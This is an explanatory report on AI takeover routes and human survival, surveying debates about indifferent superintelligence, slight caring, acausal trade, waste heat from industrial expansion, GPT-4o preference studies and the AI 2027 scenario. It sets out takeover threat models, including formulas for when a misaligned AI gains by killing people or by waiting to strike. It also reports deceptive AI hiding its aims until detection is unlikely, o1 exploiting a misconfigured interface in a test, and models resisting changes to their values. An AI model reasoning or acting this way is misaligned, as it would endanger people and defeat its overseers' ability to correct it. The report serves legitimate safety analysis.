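# How the route of an AI takeover affects whether humans survive

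## What takeover, survival and extinction mean here

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event or slow process in which AI systems come to hold effectively all power in the world while no group of people controls them. The worry usually starts from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Money, computing power and technology help with almost any aim, so a capable misaligned system could have reason to gather them and to resist people who stood in its way, even if it felt no hatred toward anyone. Most of the literature is about whether AI systems could seize power on this scale. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that writers have paid much less attention to what would then happen to humanity.

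After an AI takeover, everyone might die within days, or people might die out over a few generations because too little remained for them to live on. People might also survive, even comfortably, but with no say in what became of the world. How AI systems took power affects which of these outcomes is likely, and the routes described in the published literature differ greatly.

### What counts as a takeover

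In this report, an AI takeover means that AI systems outside any human group's control come to hold effectively all power, whether in a week or over decades. This definition excludes a dictator who rules through obedient AI. He may be just as dangerous, but in that case whether everyone else survives depends on a human's aims.

Other definitions are narrower. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt requires that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. He excludes power that they acquire through payment or trade with humans, so long as the AIs largely keep their side of the deal. He also excludes futures in which digital successors of humans, such as emulated brains, hold an appreciable part of the power. Bales likewise reserves "takeover" for AI systems that actively seize power, and treats separately a world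 that AI has made too complex for people to understand or steer. By contrast, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) counts a slow handover as a loss of control even if no AI system ever seizes power.

Suppose that AI-run firms sell people things they want, pay their debts, and after forty years own nearly everything. This is a takeover on the wider definition, provided that no human group controls the firms, but not on Greenblatt's. Carlsmith (2021) observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a misaligned system could rise mainly by peaceful means, such as supplying valuable goods and services. An estimate of how many people would survive a takeover applies only to the futures its author had in mind. If the author excluded trade in which the AIs keep their agreements, the estimate leaves out many peaceful futures and probably overstates the deaths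 from gradual displacement.

"Loss of control" is an even looser term. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers, companies and governments use it and found that it mostly means a failure to constrain the AI. They propose defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People could lose control in that sense without any AI gaining it. For instance, AI could disrupt food supply systems, which would threaten lives but would not be a takeover.

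A transfer of power to AI is not necessarily bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI systems with good aims might handle many decisions better than people do, and that refusing to hand over power could be the worse mistake. Carlsmith also allows that sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, but he is concerned about people losing power without choosing to.

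### Four outcomes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints that can overlap and that public debate tends to conflate. Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the ability to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, although people may still be alive. Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way of regaining it.

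Their scheme sorts futures by what humanity permanently loses. A slightly different division is more useful for asking who survives: everyone is dead, most people are dead, people are alive but have no influence, or people are alive and have a small, secure share of the world's resources.

Even extinction, the simplest of these outcomes, has to be defined with a time limit and a cause. Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction if the takeover causes the death of literally every human within 300 years. The window is long because extinction could be slow. If the last birth came ten years after a takeover, the last death might come a century later, and a forecaster who looked only twenty years ahead would count that future as survival. Greenblatt also defines death broadly, to include altering someone's mind without consent so drastically that a very different person results, and scanning a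 brain into a computer when the person would object on reflection. Uploads that people agree to do not count as deaths, and neither does a free and informed decision by humanity to come to an end.

The category "most people dead" could leave anywhere from thousands to billions of survivors, who might or might not be able to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki would not call any of these outcomes extinction, and they would call one irreversible collapse only with evidence that recovery had become impossible.

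People who survive without influence are permanently disempowered, and their lives could be good or miserable. Kulveit and colleagues separate relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs. Bales instead distinguishes domination, in which AI systems wield illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, which undermines people's ability to get food and shelter and to build a life worth having; and disenfranchisement, which excludes humanity from the decisions that shape civilisation. Incapacitation threatens life most directly, but Bales notes that disenfranchisement also raises the risk of extinction, because it would take many important decisions away from people who want humanity to continue.

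In the remaining outcome, people keep something of their own, perhaps land, income or a protected territory, and the AI systems continue to respect it. This share could be tiny compared with what the AIs own and still support everyone, but keeping it secure would be difficult. Carlsmith considers compromises in which humans confine a misaligned system to some domain or share power with it. He doubts they would last, because a system with long-term goals that has already taken power against people's wishes would have reason to keep taking more. If an arrangement holds for ten years and the AIs then seize what people own, it should be classed as one of the worse outcomes.

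Writers often use "existential catastrophe" for several of these outcomes, meaning roughly an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith argues that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would qualify. A probability of existential catastrophe may therefore include futures in which nobody dies, so it is not the same as a probability of extinction.

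### Why extinction takes more than a disaster

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation, and that collapse does not imply extinction, because people are spread across the globe, some depend much less than others on power grids and long supply chains, and survivors adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the people the disaster missed.

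Arithmetic makes the gap vivid. Out of roughly eight billion people, a catastrophe that killed 99% would leave eighty million. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has studied recovery from civilisational collapse, puts the number that could potentially restore the population as low as 300, according to Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. To leave fewer than that, a catastrophe would have to kill all but about one person in 27 million. (The 300 would presumably have to live near enough to find one another, so the true threshold for a scattered population is higher.)

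The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to AI. Michael Vermeer, a scientist there, wrote in Scientific American that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. The team looked at nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Its May 2025 report, which The Sociable quotes, concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of these scenarios unless some actor was trying to cause it, and that even then the actor would face significant constraints. The researchers did acknowledge that combining methods would make extinction easier to bring about, since a pathogen would not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons struck the population centres that survived it.

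Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* answers that an AI in control has no need to hurry. People will probably not regain control once they have lost it, so the AI can kill the survivors later. This is a strong objection to inferring long-run safety from people surviving the first attack, but it assumes that the AI wants the survivors dead or is at least willing to kill them.

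Everyone could also die without any such wish. Greenblatt expects that AIs with full power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill them mainly as a by-product of very fast growth in AI-run industry, which might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Living in scattered settlements would not protect people if the whole planet became uninhabitable. The findings on recovery don't help much here either. Rodriguez asked whether a collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction, with survivors of a catastrophe trying to rebuild on a damaged Earth. After a takeover, survivors would also have to deal with the AI systems.

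### Expected fatalities

Since no one knows which outcome would follow, forecasters need a way to combine them. Expected fatalities are the average share of people who die, taken over all outcomes and weighted by their probability. Suppose there is a 25% chance that everyone dies and a 75% chance that a third of people die. Then expected fatalities are

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5,

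or 50%. Greenblatt's own rough guess, about 50% expected fatalities with a 25% chance of extinction, has nearly this form.

Expected fatalities of 50% are compatible with very different chances of extinction. If exactly half of humanity were certain to die, the chance of extinction would be zero. If a coin toss decided whether everyone or no one died, it would be 50%. A person picked at random would face the same risk of death in both cases, so an estimate of survival is hard to use unless its author gives both expected fatalities and the chance of extinction.

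### The routes, and what to ask of each

The published cases fall into a few types. A single AI far stronger than everyone else may take power and then decide, without time pressure, what to do about people. An AI with only a narrow advantage may strike early, with a pathogen for example, because people could still stop it. AI may instead gradually displace people from work, government and culture until they can no longer afford to live. Or property rights may survive this displacement, so that people live on what they own. Finally, several AI systems may compete for control, with people caught between them. These cases are usually called "unipolar" when one AI or one unified group of AIs holds power, and "multipolar" when several rivals do.

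Five questions apply to all of them. One is how large the power margin is, meaning the gap between what the AI can do and what people could still do to stop or hurt it. Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill a larger share of people when the AIs are less powerful, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without mass killing. An AI that had won without total dominance might also kill people to keep its position. A wide margin removes those motives, but it also leaves people with nothing to bargain with.

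An AI may also keep people alive because it still needs them. The world's infrastructure suits human workers, and Carlsmith lists several ways an AI might get their labour, including pay, promises, persuasion and threats. Greenblatt adds that an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a transitional period. This protection lasts only as long as the need, so it matters what the AI would do once machines could take over the work.

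Writers disagree most about whether the AI would care about people at all. An indifferent AI gives no weight to whether humans live or die. Greenblatt argues that even a very small concern for human life could be enough to prevent extinction through industrial expansion, because sparing people would take very little time or resources compared with everything the AIs stood to gain. He does not think such a small concern would stop an AI from mass killing if killing made its takeover more likely to succeed. A weak preference for human survival might therefore save people after a bloodless takeover but do almost nothing to protect them during a contested one.

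Rivals can change that calculation. An AI with no rivals loses little by delaying a few weeks. But in an industrial race among several AIs that could not coordinate, an AI that slowed down for the sake of people might lose a substantial part of its resources to competitors that did not. Even AIs with some regard for human life might then let people die.

Finally, routes differ in how much time they leave people to respond. Carlsmith describes how failures short of catastrophe could prompt corrections such as product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power. A very rapid rise in AI capabilities would leave little time for such corrections, while gradual displacement would leave years. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people could not use that time to deal with problems as they emerged. But the years may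 pass without warning. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system with long-term goals could have good reason to behave well long after its release and to seek power openly only when detection no longer carried much risk.

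## One AI far stronger than everyone else

In this scenario, a single AI is so far ahead of humanity that nothing people do could threaten it. It has no rivals, and it does not need human labour because its machines can build more machines. Whether people live therefore depends almost entirely on what the AI wants. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI that gave people no weight at all would destroy all life on Earth without any malice. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied in a comment on the essay that sparing people would take almost none of the AI's resources, so their survival depends on whether the AI cares about them even slightly.

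### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

Soares assumes an AI whose goals have nothing to do with people but, like most goals, are easier to achieve with more energy and matter. An AI that starts sooner can also reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant ones beyond the reach of any probe it could send.

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take Earth's living matter as well as the asteroids, so long as burning that matter yielded more energy than collecting it used. This is his answer to the common objection that Earth is tiny and the AI could mine asteroids instead. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the biosphere would yield about as much energy as collecting ten days of the sunlight that falls on it. That would be a small, one-time gain, but enough for an AI that puts no value on people.

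Even if the AI left the biosphere alone, it would still have a use for the Sun's energy. It could collect that energy with a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's output. Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap for sunlight to reach it. One participant in the discussion under the essay would be modestly surprised if an AI dimmed the Sun by more than 20% within a couple of decades, but found it plausible within a century. On that timescale, many people alive at the takeover might live out their lives, but the outcome would still count as extinction if the last person died within Greenblatt's 300-year limit.

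Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than all of humanity, could build another with different goals. He thinks an AI would find it easier to take people apart than to watch them forever. This seems the weakest step in his argument. Other participants pointed out that the AI could confiscate the computer chips or wreck the technology needed to make more. Wrecking it might kill most of humanity, since billions of people depend on long supply chains, but it would not require killing everyone. Another participant argued that a civilisation that already had AI guards everywhere else could easily supply even several for every living person.

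MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that people could not count on trade to keep them alive. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the labour the stronger country needs from 26 hours to 25, and the weaker country's from 50 to 45. But the theorem shows only that both parties can do better by trading than by not trading, assuming both go on existing. It does not show that the stronger party does better by trading than by seizing the other's land. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but often not enough to cover the cost of their hay. Soares makes the same comparison, and notes that horses are still alive today largely because some people like them.

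All of this assumes an AI that wants as much as it can get. An AI with modest wants might take a few gigawatts and stop. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI left with a solar panel would consider it a failure and build another, because persistent systems solve harder problems and earn more money. He cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. The software failed to start, so the model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to launch a fresh copy of the software with an instruction to print the text. The episode is good evidence that training produces persistence at an assigned task, but weak evidence that a future AI would want as much as it could get. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, allows that an AI might dislike rapid change and choose not to expand quickly,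 though he suspects that its other activities could kill people anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, they name two relatively central points, that people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a small amount. Only the first point concerns what an indifferent AI would do. Soares said repeatedly in the 2023 discussion that his essay did not try to establish the second. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, he again made the claim conditional, saying that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

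### How industrial expansion would make Earth uninhabitable

Christiano thinks the by-products of very fast industrial growth are a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. Waste heat is one example, and a short calculation shows its scale.

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1,361 watts per square metre, which comes to some 175,000 TW over the disc that the planet presents to the Sun. Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the remaining 120,000 TW or so. For industry to release as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, energy use would have to double

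log₂(120,000 / 20) = log₂(6,000) ≈ 12.6 times.

The power that a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Seen from space, Earth radiates like a body at about 255 kelvin (K), which physicists call its effective temperature. If the planet had to shed twice as much heat, its effective temperature would settle at

255 K × 2^(1/4) ≈ 303 K,

which is a rise of about 48 K. The damage comes late in the expansion:

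| Doublings of today's energy use | Heat from industry | Rise in effective temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,560 TW | 1.3 K |
| 10 | 20,480 TW | 10 K |
| 12.6 | 120,000 TW | 48 K |

The surface is warmer than the effective temperature because the atmosphere traps heat. The surface averages about 15 °C today, and the same rise would take it to about 63 °C. The actual temperature would probably be higher, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. People could not live outdoors or grow food in such heat.

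Energy use growing at 2% a year takes about 440 years to double 12.6 times. If AI-run industry doubled every year, this would take less than 13 years, and if it doubled every month, about one year. The oceans would delay the warming somewhat, since 120,000 TW would take roughly two years to heat even their top hundred metres by 48 K. Boiling the oceans away entirely, as in Greenblatt's example, would take about a thousand years at 120,000 TW, or require far more industry, and people without shelter would die long before then.

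The calculation applies only to heat that industry adds on Earth, such as heat from fusion reactors or from power beamed down from orbit. Solar farms on the ground mostly use sunlight that the planet would have absorbed anyway, though they would compete with crops for land. An AI could also put its factories in space, where their heat would harm no one. It could therefore expand without killing people, and whether it would do so depends on how much it would lose by sparing them.

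### The cost of sparing people

Yudkowsky calculates how much sunlight an AI would lose by leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for Earth. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or slightly less than half a billionth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. Yudkowsky means the comparison only as an answer to people who think superintelligences will leave Earth alone simply because the Solar System is large. He grants that an AI that wanted people alive could keep them alive with very little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

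Christiano puts the most weight on how little an AI would give up by letting people live. He guesses that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. Most of this gain would come from speed, since keeping Earth livable would slow the AI's expansion, more likely by about a month than by a year. The energy in the biosphere is negligible by comparison, and so are the resources a very powerful AI would need to make sure that people could never seriously inconvenience it.

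Humanity produces roughly $100 trillion of goods and services a year, and a trillionth of that is $100. Christiano observes that people spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on causes such as the environment, the good treatment of fictional characters, and respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist. If an AI had even a minor concern like these for human survival, that concern would outweigh everything the AI could gain from people's atoms, but a slight wish to see people dead would be just as decisive.

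Greenblatt reaches similar figures and estimates separately what different ways of keeping people alive would require. Preserving Earth's environment would use the most resources, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually control. Wrecking the planet and keeping people in shelters would use less. He thinks this would delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Keeping people only as uploads might use about a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources. An AI that cared only a little about people might therefore choose shelters or uploads, and the survivors might lose Earth's natural environment.

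These figures are guesses, by people who have thought about the problem, that nobody can check against experience. But the argument has a lot of room for error. If the true figure were a thousand times Christiano's upper one, it would be a millionth, equivalent to $100 million a year out of today's world economy.

### Where slight caring could come from

An AI might have picked up some concern for people during training. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay from the same online forum, suggests that AI systems that were trained on human writing, or that people partly succeeded in giving good values, might regard humanity roughly as people would regard a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would want to save such a civilisation from dying out if they could do so safely while giving up almost nothing. Christiano argues more generally that minds form their preferences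 in messy ways, and that there are many ways to care a little about the civilisation that created you. He knows of no concrete example of an intelligent system that would reliably not care at all.

Greenblatt also thinks someone else might give the AI something in return for keeping people alive. The AI could eventually meet aliens who valued human survival, and it might keep people alive in case the aliens would trade for it. He puts more weight on acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because each can predict that the other will reciprocate. In Christiano's example, humans elsewhere in the universe who kept control of their own AI could simulate AIs that falsely believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that treat people kindly. A real AI that had taken over could not be sure it was outside such a simulation, and it would give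 up little by using a billionth of its resources to keep people alive in case it was inside one.

In his original Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt thought it about 85% likely that an AI in control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. In a later comment on them, he put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping people alive at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would supply the motive at 75%, provided that the AIs cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. Much of his optimism therefore depends on beings that no one has observed and on a form of trade that many people doubt is possible. Soares says that one strand of the reasoning, that an agent should cooperate with similar agents elsewhere because their choices mirror its own, has seemed like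 mumbo-jumbo whenever he has looked at it closely.

Even someone who believes in such trade might not expect it to save people. Another participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God just in case, which is weaker if there are several possible gods with different demands. Some distant buyers might want humanity free and flourishing, but others might want a frozen copy to study, and the AI could satisfy more of them by storing people than by letting them live. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for people as death. Another reader accepted the structure of his argument but gave only about 1% to concern instilled by training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of a quantum multiverse, and 5–10% to aliens.

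### Is a little caring easier to instil than a lot?

Soares rejects the idea that an AI would care slightly about humans by default. He thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes vastly more capable and reflects on its own goals, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. He relies partly on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone will not make an AI kind. He also thinks human values are fragile, meaning that a powerful optimiser pursuing something slightly different from what people value would produce a future worth very little to them.

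In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also in the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating alignment as a single scale. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time does not necessarily hold 95% of human values, and may not set aside even a small share of the universe for people. *niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness evolved because it tended to go along with reproductive success, and that the human version of it is full of particular details. A very different mind that filled in those details differently would probably end up with something people would not recognise as kindness.

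The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones companies are likely to build. One participant in the Redwood Research discussion made this point to argue against treating AI development as a random draw from all possible minds. Developers train their systems on human language and select them for being helpful to people. Greenblatt argues that humans give some weight to the wishes of other intelligent beings even though this looks like a narrow target, and that AIs may well acquire a small preference of the same kind without much deliberate effort. His critics reply that humans are a single example. One of them asked whether alignment shouldn't also be fairly easy if a little caring comes so easily, since developers would only need to amplify it.

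Greenblatt's position survives the question, because an AI could care about people at a rate of one part in a billion and still take over. That concern would have to outweigh nearly everything else for the AI to obey its developers or leave the future in human hands. But the position assumes that the concern is part of the AI's settled goals and is about the right thing, both of which are necessary for it to save people. When a reader suggested that language models already seemed to care about people, Soares answered that a model's skill at predicting how a caring person would sound is not much evidence that the model itself cares. He would expect any real concern to be for things that accompany human welfare today but would no longer do so once the AI had the power to get exactly what it wanted.

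Neither side can settle this in advance. Christiano's claim is more modest because it requires only a fair chance that an AI would care slightly about humans, and he criticises Soares for overconfidence about how advanced AI will think. Soares conceded a good deal in his reply. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, and he does not claim to be highly confident that humanity would be denied a small future on a converted asteroid.

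### When a little caring would not be enough

An AI that prefers people alive, other things being equal, may still let them die, because even if keeping them alive took only a billionth of the resources within its reach, that would be an enormous amount. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies within reach at about four billion. A billionth of those is four galaxies, each with roughly a hundred billion stars.

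An AI that values human survival slightly and galaxies much more may put all its resources into galaxies. A participant in the Redwood Research discussion compared this to buying fruit. If he values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, he buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of his budget on apples.

This can be made precise. Let *N* be the number of galaxies within reach, *v* the value the AI places on each of them, *h* the value it places on human survival, and *c* the share of galaxies that sparing people would cost. If every galaxy is worth as much as the last, the AI spares people only when

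*h* > *c* × *N* × *v*.

With *c* at one billionth and *N* at four billion, the AI must value humanity more than four galaxies. But if extra resources matter less to it the more it already has, the size of the universe may not matter. If its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources, giving up a share *c* lowers that satisfaction by about *c*, whether it owns one galaxy or four billion, so a very small *h* is enough.

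An AI that places some value on human lives may still be unwilling to give up enough resources to spare them. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains a thousand from each star, and thought it would slow its expansion to spare people. But this AI would give up at most eight million stars to save all eight billion people. Christiano's lowest figure for what sparing them would take is a trillionth of four billion galaxies, or about 400 million stars.

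Greenblatt accepts that caring of this kind would fail, but by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a small share of whatever one has, however much that turns out to be. People often behave this way. He says that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to obtain one more galaxy. The critic agreed that many humans are like this but thought it a poor description of systems trained by reinforcement learning, the method of rewarding an AI for good results. So the fact that sparing people would take only a small share of an AI's resources helps only if the AI thinks in proportions or feels bound not to kill those who already exist. Christiano's comparison with $100 a year illustrates how small the share is but omits this assumption.

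Impatience could also make a month's delay matter more to the AI. Greenblatt notes that his argument fails if the AI loses much more than one part in a million of what it values by waiting a month. An AI that discounted the future by only 1% a year would lose about 0.08%, eight hundred times that limit. It would need a much stronger concern for people to spare them. Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they would care less about rewards that arrive after a long struggle, and that they would be readier to accept deals from people. This makes them rarer among AIs that take power, but it does not protect people if one of them does.

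Then there is plain neglect. Human organisations are notoriously bad at carrying out tiny, cheap priorities that have nothing to do with their main work, and Greenblatt thinks it possible that an AI might sincerely want people alive and never get around to it. He considers this unlikely, since an AI reorganising a whole planet would be better placed to attend to small matters. The AI might also have some particular plan for Earth. Christiano mentions one that wants to turn this planet into a giant data centre, or that just doesn't like humans very much, and he thinks such preferences a likelier cause of death than pure indifference. (He considers war between AI systems likelier still.)

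### What the AI might keep instead

An AI that valued humanity might not value the people who happen to be alive. Soares argues that humans with the power to preserve nature might well alter it deeply, for example to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI that regarded humans in a similar way might replace them with an improved facsimile, which Soares counts as killing them.

In the supplement to the book, he and Yudkowsky list other ways that a small amount of goodwill could go wrong. The AI might grant any wish that anyone made, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the moral views of the 2020s. It might upload everyone into a simulation and leave them alone, and the first people to master the software might become permanent dictators. They offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. Several of these outcomes would leave people alive, so they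 better support the claim that slight goodwill would not produce a good future than the claim that it would not prevent extinction.

A harder case for survival came up in the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. An AI unwilling to use even the resources needed to upload people could let everyone die, then recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives when doing so was less inconvenient. Humanity's future would then include nobody now living. Under Greenblatt's definition this would be extinction, because he does not count people an AI creates later without any real continuity with those now living.

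Whether an AI that cares about humans would keep existing people alive depends on the form its caring takes. If it wants the world to contain humans, copies or edited versions may serve its purpose better than the originals. But an AI that respects beings who already exist has a reason to leave actual people alone, even if it would never have created them. One commenter on Soares's essay thought this second attitude likely to arise in AIs with messy values drawn from human culture, and noted that it need not involve any special fondness for humans and would protect octopus people just as well. Greenblatt also has in mind an AI that respects what people themselves want. Soares and Yudkowsky have given good reasons to doubt that fondness alone would keep anyone alive. They have said less against restraint toward existing beings, beyond their general claim that only a narrow range of AI values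 would turn out well for people.

### What current models prefer

Researchers can at least study whether today's models value human lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it preferred, and repeated the question with the order reversed. They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly the model favours it. Larger models answered more consistently. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, where the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

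To compare lives, the researchers varied the quantities. They modelled the value of *N* units of some good *X* as

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*,

with *a* and *b* fitted separately for each good, and worked out how many units of one good the model treated as equal to a given amount of another. OpenAI's GPT-4o came out willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. When asked directly, the same model might deny favouring one country's people over another's.

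The results are disturbing, but they don't show that GPT-4o is indifferent to people, since a model that ranks some lives above others still values lives. The logarithmic curve is relevant to the argument about galaxies because it means that each additional unit counts for less. With that kind of preference, a small concern for people could survive in a very rich AI. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers fitted the curve to choices about numbers of lives and similar goods, and a model could value lives this way and still value every galaxy equally.

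Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later. GPT-4o discounted future money roughly as humans do, steeply at first and then more gently. An AI with anything like human impatience would far exceed Greenblatt's limit of one part in a million per month. But GPT-4o may be reproducing what it learned from human writing about money, and its choices about $1,000 are weak evidence of how a superintelligence would weigh a month's delay in reaching other stars.

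Larger models also tended to be strongly averse to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, which is mildly reassuring. They were less willing to have their values changed in future. That would make bad values harder to correct, but it might help a slight concern for people to last.

None of these tests measured what the dispute depends on, which is the share of its resources an AI would give up to keep humanity alive if it could do as it liked. The models were choosing between sentences, with nothing at stake. In a separate test with open-ended questions, the largest models picked the option with their highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, so these utilities imperfectly predict even what the models say, let alone what they would do. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and developers have since trained much more capable systems by different methods. Soares could accept all these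 measurements and still expect an AI's concern for people to vanish or shift to something else as the AI grew more powerful. Christiano could reasonably answer that nobody has shown this would happen.

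## An AI with a narrow advantage that strikes with a pathogen

An AI that people could still switch off or defeat has a reason to kill them that a far stronger AI lacks, because mass death might remove the people who could stop it. Discussions of such an attack often focus on pathogens, which can kill on a huge scale without an army. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* ends with an AI killing humanity with biological weapons, and a RAND study from the same year examines whether an AI could kill everyone. Together, they suggest that a narrow advantage might be enough to kill a great many people but probably not everyone.

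### Why a smaller power margin can be deadlier

Suppose an AI has a chance *p* of taking power without mass killing, and that mass killing would raise this chance by *d*. Let control of the world be worth 1 to the AI and the survival of humanity be worth *s*. If it kills, it can expect *p* + *d*. If it holds back, it can expect about *p* + *s*, since people live whether it wins or loses. It therefore does better by killing when

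*d* > *s*.

An AI that values human survival at a billionth of everything it could gain might still spare people during an industrial expansion. But if an attack raised its chance of winning from 90% to 91%, the gain *d* would be 0.01, which is ten million times the value it places on human survival. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts anything above a thousandth as a large motivation to keep people alive, but a gain of 0.01 is still ten times that threshold. He thinks the deaths from the takeover itself would fall greatly only if the AI cared much more about people, for example if human survival were one of its main aims.

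The power margin matters because *d* cannot exceed 1 − *p*. An AI with a 60% chance of winning peacefully could raise that chance by up to 40 percentage points by killing, while an AI already certain to win would gain nothing. For a concern of one part in a billion to guarantee restraint, the AI would have to be at least 99.9999999% sure of winning without bloodshed, and few plans of any kind are that certain to succeed.

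Killing people could also make the AI less likely to win. It might provoke survivors into destroying data centres, or wreck the power supply that the AI runs on. Then *d* is negative, and even an AI that cares nothing for people has reason not to kill them. When the AI's advantage is narrow, human survival therefore depends more on how an attack would affect the AI's chances of winning than on whether the AI cares slightly about people.

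### How *AI 2027* ends

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional account of the next few years of AI development. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The story has two endings, and everyone dies in the one called "race". There, an invented American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is secretly working against it. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose overriding goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

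By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still shut it down if they tried. Its advantage is still narrow, and it doesn't strike. It makes itself useful to officials, trades favours, and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it.

Waiting is often the better choice for an AI whose power is growing. Let *p*₁ be its chance of winning if it strikes now, *p*₂ its chance if it strikes later, and *q* the chance that people discover or replace it in the meantime. Striking now is better only if

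*p*₁ > (1 − *q*) × *p*₂.

If an AI has a 30% chance of succeeding now and would have a 95% chance later, it should wait unless it thinks people are more than about 68% likely to stop it first. An early strike therefore makes most sense for an AI that expects to be shut down or retrained soon, or that fears a rival will overtake it. In *AI 2027*, officials come to trust Agent-5 so completely that it has little reason to hurry.

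In 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones in which AI plans the construction of factories and robots. Each country's AI warns its own military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. In 2029, the two governments agree to replace both systems with a single one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone but is really a compromise between the two AIs' aims. By early 2030, the robot economy has filled its zones and needs the land where people live. Consensus-1 builds around them for about three months and then, in mid-2030, releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours. Drones kill the survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

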